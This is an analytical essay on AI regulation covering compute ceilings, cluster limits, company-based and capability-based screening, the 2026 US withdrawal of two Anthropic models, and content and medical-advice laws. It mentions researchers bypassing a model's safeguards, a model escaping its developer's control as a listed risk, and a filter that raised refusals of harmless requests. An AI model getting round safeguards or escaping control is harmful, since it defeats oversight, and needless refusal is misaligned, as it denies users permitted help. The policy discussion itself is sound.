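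Besides setting a ceiling, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient algorithms and chips, because otherwise a given ability would keep getting cheaper until ordinary computers became dangerous. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a compute limit would fail without it.

### What a limit on small clusters buys

To catch undeclared training runs, Scher and colleagues would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

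The number 16 comes from how long a forbidden run would take on a cluster that nobody monitors. One H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format, but chips rarely reach full speed in training. At 40% of peak, 16 of them perform

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations a year.

Sixteen hidden chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations and about 500 years to reach 10^26, California's threshold. Scher and colleagues use less reassuring assumptions, a faster 8-bit format and chips running at half their peak speed, and get two years for 10^24. At that speed, the chips could complete a run of 10^22 operations, which ought to be monitored, in about a week, but could hardly complete a forbidden run before they became obsolete.

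This protection disappears if owners can join several small clusters. Ten of them would reach 10^24 in six months at the slower rate. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job.

A limit as low as 16 chips makes sense only with a very low ceiling. If the ceiling were 10^26, a government could leave clusters of 1,600 H100s unmonitored, and each would still need five years to reach it. The other proposals have higher ceilings, so their speed limits are much higher too. Measured by the H100's 16-bit speed, *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters above roughly 10,000 chips, and Aguirre would forbid those above roughly 100,000. At full speed, the largest cluster *A Narrow Path* allows would take just over three years to reach 10^27, while the largest Aguirre allows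 would take less than four months. His cluster limit does little by itself to prevent a forbidden run, so prevention would depend mostly on licensing and inspection.

A 16-chip limit would affect very few hobbyists, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so universities and start-ups would bear much of the burden. They would still own their chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a light burden because cloud customers already work this way. It would be heavier for an organisation that can't let its data leave the building.

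Declared facilities would face more paperwork than under any current compute law. Governments would update a register of every chip at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving one. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. These rules would apply to clusters that only run finished models as well as those that train new ones, because an inspector can't tell which a cluster is doing without inspecting it.

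MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. A reader of its post on thresholds objected that if superintelligence turned out to need very little compute, enforcing a limit would be impractical, and that a sound plan should not depend on enforcing one. MIRI gave enforceability little weight when it chose its limits. This is defensible if the aim is to work out what safety would require, but the treaty's lowest limits might mainly restrict people who already intend to comply.

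### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a ceiling is losing the benefits of larger models. Scher and colleagues concede this, along with losses to industry and financial markets. They answer that people could keep using existing models and that the treaty's technical body could authorise larger training runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But their main reply is that they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Anyone who accepts those odds will find the lost benefits small by comparison. But only a minority of respondents gave odds that high, and someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would be giving up decades of progress for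 a much smaller reduction in risk.

Prior permission also gives whoever grants it a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, every run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a Brazilian university could lose a project because of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since perhaps one to ten people would control it. They add that governments can limit abuse by defining inspectors' powers narrowly and sharing them among countries. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it doesn't address the advantage a ceiling gives established companies, which could go on selling models above the limit while nobody else could train a rival.

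Some states may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. Their treaty would deny non-members advanced chips and allow sanctions against them. As a last resort, members could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that frightened states would attack anyway, and that agreed rules would restrain them. The rules would require states to try other means first, except in emergencies, and to end their attacks once the facility stopped this work.

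The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a run costing little more than a million dollars could become grounds for an attack, even though MIRI considers today's models of that size harmless. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that even one such failure would be too many with superintelligence.

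A ceiling may also be very hard to remove. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting theirs once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and broadly agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Either the United States or China could veto any increase, and a country that benefited from the halt would have a reason to do so. The evidence may be hard to get as well, because researchers would have to show that large models are safe while working mostly with small ones.

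MIRI gives a partial answer in explaining its thresholds. Forecasts of what a larger model will do are unreliable now because algorithms and data keep changing. If a halt froze both, researchers might be able to predict with some confidence what each increase in compute would bring, and governments could raise the limit in small steps. The treaty also provides for tests of the models it permits and a review conference every three years. It has no expiry date, though, so the ceiling stays unless members agree to change it or a state leaves after giving a year's notice. Hawley and Blumenthal's much milder programme would instead end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

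## Screening by company or by tested capability

Licences and ceilings, like the lighter filters, depend on the size of a training run. In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked whether a law should pick out models by their cost and number of computations, or by their actual risks "regardless of these factors" (Newsom, 2024). He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill would hold a large model to strict standards even for trivial tasks, without considering whether anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

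These two complaints call for different laws. To catch dangerous small models, officials would need to find out what many more models can do, while the complaint about trivial tasks suggests regulating uses rather than models. Newsom didn't say how anyone would establish a model's actual risks before its release. The blogger thezvi, who defended the bill, agreed that this was the key question but saw the alternative as letting developers build dangerous systems unsafely and imposing restrictions afterwards. California's later law, SB 53, kept a compute threshold and added a revenue test. Other critics of compute thresholds would go further and look first at the company, or at what its models do in tests.

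### Supervising the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, whatever models they build. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better.

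Their argument is based on how developers now combine models with other software and with each other. A company could run hundreds of small models in parallel on one job, each trained with too little compute to cross any threshold. It might also own a very capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker one that does. Together, the two could create a danger that an inspector would miss by examining each separately.

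Developers also constantly retrain, adjust and combine their models, which makes it hard to define "new" in a law that requires a report on every new model. A strict definition would produce reports on trivial changes, while a loose one would let companies leave out a dangerous change. A company-based rule could avoid the need for a definition by having each developer report at regular intervals on any major abilities it had discovered in its systems, and again whenever it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

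Some risks have little to do with any particular model, so a rule about models does not address them. A foreign government might steal an efficient training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. A company might also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such incidents.

American regulators supervise many banks and insurers as companies, with duties that depend on characteristics such as size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like medicines, which regulators approve one product at a time. A pill that has left the factory usually can't become riskier because of what its manufacturer does later, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous.

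The comparison works well for a model that people use through the developer's own service, since the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time. It is less convincing for open-weight models, because once a developer has published the parameters, supervising the company has little effect on that model, though it may still influence whether the company publishes the next one.

A 2026 proposal on Lawfare, also inspired by finance, calls for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law for every frontier developer. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The body would still need a way to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

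### A small firm and a large one

A spending test can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes about $70 million in chip time. At that price, a company with an annual research budget of $300 million could train a model above California's threshold and stay far below the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule. A compute threshold would cover this company, but neither rule would cover a laboratory with a specialised tool for designing toxic molecules, because such a tool needs little compute or money.

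Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. If only a few smaller firms had such models, a legislature could write a separate company-based rule for them. If many firms had them, it might consider strict controls on possessing and using powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer heavy spending on defences for critical infrastructure, and admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem. Their case therefore depends on the most serious risks staying concentrated, for now, in the five to ten American firms they count at the frontier.

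A large firm with harmless models presents the opposite problem. Suppose a carmaker spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software. The sample rule leaves it out because the software isn't meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. But that exemption depends on how the research is described, which lawyers can dispute much more easily than a sum of money. A retailer that spent the same amount on general-purpose models would probably be covered, even if its models always lagged behind its rivals'.

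How much this matters depends on the duties. If the retailer only had to state regularly that it had found no dangerous abilities, the cost would be very small. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention, without endorsing it, oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. Imposing that on the retailer would waste a lot of money and the time of scarce inspectors.

Spending of $1 billion is hard to hide, and large companies already record it in their accounts. Someone would still have to decide how much of a data centre's cost counts as research when the same chips also serve customers. A developer might also split its research among subsidiaries so that none reaches the limit. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks, for example by treating companies under common control as one in banking law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be particularly obvious in an industry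 with so few leading firms.

They also suggest a compromise in which training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under supervision. A law could instead require both a large model and a large budget, or accept either. If either were enough, the $300 million company would be covered as soon as it trained its large model, but it would not be covered if the law required both.

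### Anthropic's mixed design

Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 builds on a policy framework that the company published in June. According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. It would exempt rich companies that build only small models and small companies that train very large ones.

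A developer can meet the framework's financial test through either revenue or research spending, so the test covers companies that a revenue test alone would miss. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and nothing to sell would meet it. The same laboratory would not count as a "large" developer under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which requires more than $50 million in revenue as well as heavy spending.

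Once a company is covered, the draft relies on evidence about its particular models rather than on size. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The department could ask a judge to block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

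The draft is private, and Anthropic has a stake in its contents because the company would have to obey the law and the bill would override some state rules. In *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report published in The Business Times, a company spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The company would not say how lawmakers had received it.

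### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability-based rule would answer Newsom's objection most directly, because it applies to any model that does something dangerous in a test, however small the model or its developer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define frontier models. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks, and officials would update it as models changed.

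A rule based on tested capability can't apply until there is a model to test. Testing during training gives earlier warning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish at that stage and may not be settled yet.

They also worry that a capability-based rule would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the company under regulation. This would be especially damaging now, because the public learns much of what it knows about these risks from the developers' own research. A compute threshold or a spending test avoids the problem because it applies whatever the capability tests find. A law could also reduce the problem by making capability tests compulsory, but it would then need another way to decide who has to take them.

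Results also depend on how evaluators run the test. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, and released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. An evaluator who put ordinary hacking requests to both would get very different results. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to test the underlying model or the product customers receive and, if it tests the product, how hard the evaluator should try to get around the safeguards.

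### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI announced models with advanced hacking abilities. The order sets up voluntary capability screening. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a developer may submit a model to the government, which measures its cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer is asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

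The developer and the government can also choose together which partners get early access. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or prior approval of new models, so a developer may refuse to take part. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would presumably pass unnoticed.

A secret benchmark makes it harder for developers to train a model to perform well or badly on it. But developers also can't work out in advance whether a model will be covered, as anyone can with a compute threshold. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres act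 as independent assessors, while the government still makes the final decision.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. On 9 October, Liu still found no public definition of a covered frontier model in the order and no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It is unclear whether the administration has since published any of the framework.

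### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by a different route. On 12 June, three days after the models' release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He demanded that the company apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), which quotes the letter. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

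Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to respond, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Checking the nationality of each person who logs in would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained on Mondaq that many businesses build such models into their own tools and automated systems, and a foreign employee may use one of these without opening an Anthropic account.

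The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The concern followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

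Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the bypass had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

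Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, although the government may have had other evidence.

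Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand because the law did not require it for this kind of letter.

### Whether using a model is an export

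Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that an export needs a licence because the export might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

The law firm Mayer Brown wrote on Mondaq that the hacking abilities reported in these models gave the security concern some factual basis. But it said a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person had no precedent under these powers. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department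 lacked that power.

The government could argue that access to a model gives away some of its technology, since a rival can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument a poor fit with existing rules. Those rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreign nationals in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

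The department began to ease the restrictions three days later. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first because officials could approve its few users individually.

On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new filter to block the reported technique, which also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose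 the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026) reported that he publicly described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### Stopping a release without a standard

The June order was easy to enforce. One letter took two models offline around the world within hours, because customers could reach them only through Anthropic and its commercial partners. A similar order would not have affected copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

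But nobody outside the government could have predicted the order from a published rule. If Reuters' source is right, even official testing and approval before release did not protect Anthropic. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick which standards and evidence the department had used, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Developers would need to know these things to avoid a similar order.

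The two sides also had no agreed standard for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that would rate a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. Officials could use a scale like this to compare developers, but they would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

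The government has a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. If a model really were helping a foreign military break into computers, a long rule-making process would be too slow, and publishing the evidence might teach other people the technique. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a published standard doesn't rule out emergency action. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional suspension, with a time limit and a right to challenge it in court.

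An informal power to stop releases can also make voluntary requests harder to refuse. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Sam Altman said the company did not think the process was quite optimal. Axios described the June order as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. A developer that wants to avoid a sudden shutdown may well treat a request as an instruction, and it would have none of the deadlines or rights of appeal that a licensing law would normally contain.

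Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its draft bill would grant that power only when there was a near-term risk of disaster. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report came nowhere near showing such a risk. If the government had stronger evidence that it didn't disclose, the bill would have required officials to convince a judge of it. The bill would also prevent officials from acting on an early warning that was real but not yet that grave. When a capability-based law sets its standard, it has to choose between the risk of blocking releases on weak evidence and the risk of failing to act on early warnings.

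## Restricting content and advice

A law can also forbid a harmful result directly, so officials do not have to predict which models will be dangerous. A licensing board that finds a chatbot claiming to be a nurse can act without knowing how much compute the developer used, how much money the developer has or how the model scores in tests.

### The case for regulating use

Rules on content and advice target specific harms. A ban on fake sexual images, for example, applies only to people who make them and companies whose tools let them, whereas a compute threshold inevitably covers some harmless models. The ban also applies to models of any size, which answers Governor Newsom's complaint that compute thresholds miss dangerous small models.

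Such rules often need little new law. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate companies, point out that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. A legislature may only have to extend an existing prohibition to cover AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), California began restricting the use of medical titles in 1980, but the restrictions expressly covered only people and corporations that misrepresented themselves. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argues similarly that someone who poses as a doctor and gives advice that makes a patient ill is criminally liable, so the same standard should apply to chatbots. The comparison is a little loose because nobody can prosecute a chatbot, so legislators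 have to decide which person or company is responsible for it.

A rule about use also leaves research unregulated. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its advocates say it lets developers experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. A laboratory could train a model of any size and study it for years, with no duties until it offered the model to others or somebody misused it. This is a serious gap for anyone who worries about models that companies use only internally.

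### A ban on specified material

Banning even a fairly well-defined kind of material takes a lot of drafting. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amends the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images, video or audio of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. The Council and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December and makes no exception for systems already on the market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

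The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person. It excludes cartoons and brightened or captioned copies of existing intimate pictures, because such copies expose nothing more. Consent must be explicit and specific to generating the material, so permission to use someone's holiday photos wouldn't be enough. The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent and includes entirely synthetic material. Where national law gives them a defence, police may still generate this material in investigations, and testers may try to elicit it to check whether a system complies.

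Liability depends on a company's role. The Act calls a company that puts a system on the market a provider, and one that uses a system in its work a deployer. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system intended for making the forbidden material, such as an app that undresses people in photographs. It also breaks the law, even without bad intentions, if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. This apparently applies even if nobody can identify a victim.

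A deployer is liable only if it uses a system to make the material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for car advertisements is not liable, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, criminal law applies to the teenager and the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the tool.

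The recitals, which explain the law's articles, list refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. The European Union treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. This standard can rise as safeguards improve, without a new law, but providers can't be sure in advance that they comply.

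Open-weight models are the hardest case. Providers have to anticipate attempts to get around their safeguards "without significant technical modification", but it is unclear from the text whether briefly retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals counts as significant. If it does, a developer who publishes a model that refuses properly has probably done enough to comply. Otherwise, publishing the weights of a capable image model could be legally very risky.

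### Limits on professional advice

American states have tried several ways of limiting professional advice, and their texts differ in whom they hold liable and what that party must have known.

| Law or bill | Who is liable | What it forbids | Required knowledge or intent | Enforcement | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Any person or company | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | None stated | Up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
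| Nevada, AB 406 | Companies that operate or provide AI systems | Offering AI "specifically programmed" for mental health care, or claiming that AI can provide it | Knowledge, for claims the system itself makes | Up to $15,000 per violation | In force since July 2025 |
| California, AB 489 | Developers and deployers | Terms implying that a licensed person gives the health advice | None stated | Action by licensing boards; each use is a separate violation | In force since January 2026 |
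| New York, S7263 as introduced | Companies that run chatbots | Substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | None for damages; wilful violators also pay legal costs | Private lawsuits | Not law; later amended |
| New York, S10675 | Companies that run chatbots | Impersonating a licensed professional | The company must knowingly permit it | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Not law |

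Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy through the General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Licensed therapists may use AI for appointments and records, but may not let it counsel clients or detect their emotions. The state's professional regulator, IDFPR, presents the law as protection for patients in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025).

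Improving someone's mental health is such a broad aim that the definition might cover a general chatbot that comforts a lonely user. The law exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, but it doesn't make clear whether a conversation written for one user counts.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is narrower on this point. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), the governor signed it on 5 June 2025, less than a month before it took effect. A general chatbot that starts offering something like therapy would probably not break the law, since nobody "specifically programmed" it to do that. The company would still be liable if it advertised that the chatbot could provide professional care. Weak safeguards matter less here than under the European ban, because failing to prevent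 therapy-like answers isn't itself an offence.

Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny people a new form of safe and effective treatment. The objection applies at least as strongly in Illinois, where a company can't offer a program as therapy without a licensed professional, however strong the evidence that it helps patients.

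California regulates AI systems' use of medical titles but not the advice they give. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bill clarifies that existing rules on medical titles apply to companies that develop or deploy AI. The prohibition in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) covers both advertising and what the system tells users. The law became operative on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

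New York's proposals began close to Illinois's approach and have moved towards California's. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) reproduces the first Assembly version, which would have stopped chatbots from giving "any medical or psychological advice". A month later, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), bill S7263, dropped that phrase but still covered any substantive answer that would amount to unlicensed practice of medicine, law or another listed profession. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not have been a defence.

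Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that S7263 excludes developers that only license their technology to others. A hospital that rented a chatbot would therefore be liable for its answers, while the model's developer would be liable only for chatbots it ran itself. A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in a January 2026 *Memorandum in Support*.

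In August 2026 Gonzalez introduced a narrower bill, S10675, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its terms or safeguards. The bill presumes that operators know a chatbot can't lawfully practise medicine or law, so they could not plead ignorance of licensing rules. But the attorney general would apparently still have to show that the operator knew about the impersonation.

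Neither Senate bill is law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate amended S7263 in May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still listed it there on 20 November. Gonzalez introduced the August bill after the legislature adjourned, and the Senate referred it to the same committee.

### Testing and filing in China

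China combines content restrictions with checks before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research kept out of public use. They prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, promotes violence or is obscene, and they hold providers responsible for what their services generate. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

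In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set pass marks for this assessment. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a bank it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those sampled from a bank it should answer. The last requirement prevented a model from doing well by refusing everything.

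Separate Chinese rules took effect in July 2026 for services that imitate human personality, such as AI companions. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers remind users that they were talking to a machine, and intervene when users showed signs of dependence or suicidal distress. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reported in June that New York lawmakers had passed a bill to keep minors away from chatbot features that simulate emotional relationships, and that Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it. To enforce rules like these, an inspector may have to read weeks of conversation, because each answer could be harmless by itself.

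### A duty to prevent help with attacks

Legislators tend to require precautions against weapons and cyberattacks, because waiting for a victim to complain would be too late. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure to comply caused one. A careless developer could therefore have been liable for these damages without intending harm, but only if a critical harm had occurred.

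New York's RAISE Act covers similar dangers. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events their systems enable. But the specific duties it lists are more modest. Developers must write safety plans, alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, and register with a new state office. It isn't clear that a developer who did all this would be liable merely because a criminal got a useful answer from its system.

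Both texts have a compute threshold, so they would not cover a small model that gave the same help. They therefore lack one of the main advantages of regulating use. A legislature could instead follow the example of the European ban on intimate images and prohibit any system, whatever its size, that foreseeably gives serious help with a weapon and lacks adequate safeguards. But deciding whether an answer gives serious help takes an expert, and a precise public list of forbidden answers might help attackers.

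### One medical answer under three rules

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had burning stomach pain for two weeks and takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. She asks what to take. The chatbot replies that the ibuprofen may be irritating her stomach, so she should stop taking it and could try paracetamol for her knee and an antacid for her stomach. It adds that she needs a doctor urgently if her stools turn black or she vomits blood.

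A ban on medical advice, like the one in the first Assembly version of New York's bill, would forbid this answer even though the advice is sensible, because the chatbot has suggested a cause and recommended medicines for her own condition. To be sure of complying, the operator would have to make the chatbot decline and send her to a doctor. The chatbot would probably also have to leave out the warning about black stools, which is medical advice too and perhaps the most important thing for her to know. A general statement that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach is harder to classify, because it becomes something like advice when it answers a question about her own pain.

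The same answer is lawful under California's ban on posing as a doctor. It would be unlawful if the chatbot wrote that "as a physician" it advised her to stop the ibuprofen, although the advice would be just as good. A chatbot that told her to double her dose would not break this law, provided it didn't imply that a licensed person was advising her. An inspector can look for titles and similar phrases without any medical knowledge, but the rule protects her only from trusting the chatbot because she thinks a licensed person is advising her. California's law makes no exception for users who ask a chatbot to play a doctor. New York's August bill would excuse the operator only if she had intentionally got around the operator's terms or safeguards.

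California also requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to warn patients when they use generative AI to write to them about clinical information. The message must disclose the use of AI and explain how to contact a human. If her clinic ran the chatbot, the answer would be lawful only with this notice. The duty doesn't cover a general chatbot that she uses at home, although both New York Senate bills would make operators tell users that they are talking to AI. A notice is easy to check and keeps useful advice available, but it doesn't make a dangerous dose safer and does little for someone who has stopped reading it.

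None of these rules depends on whether the answer is correct. S7263 as introduced comes closest in practice. The woman could sue only for actual damages, so good advice would rarely lead to a successful claim. The operator would still have to decide in advance which answers to risk giving.

### Where the burden falls

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can be as onerous as rules on models, and are often much more so. A rule on frontier models affects a handful of developers directly, while a rule on uses may affect every hospital or employer that buys AI. If compliance costs discourage these customers, developers lose business and have less reason to build better models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some use-based rules but give them less weight.

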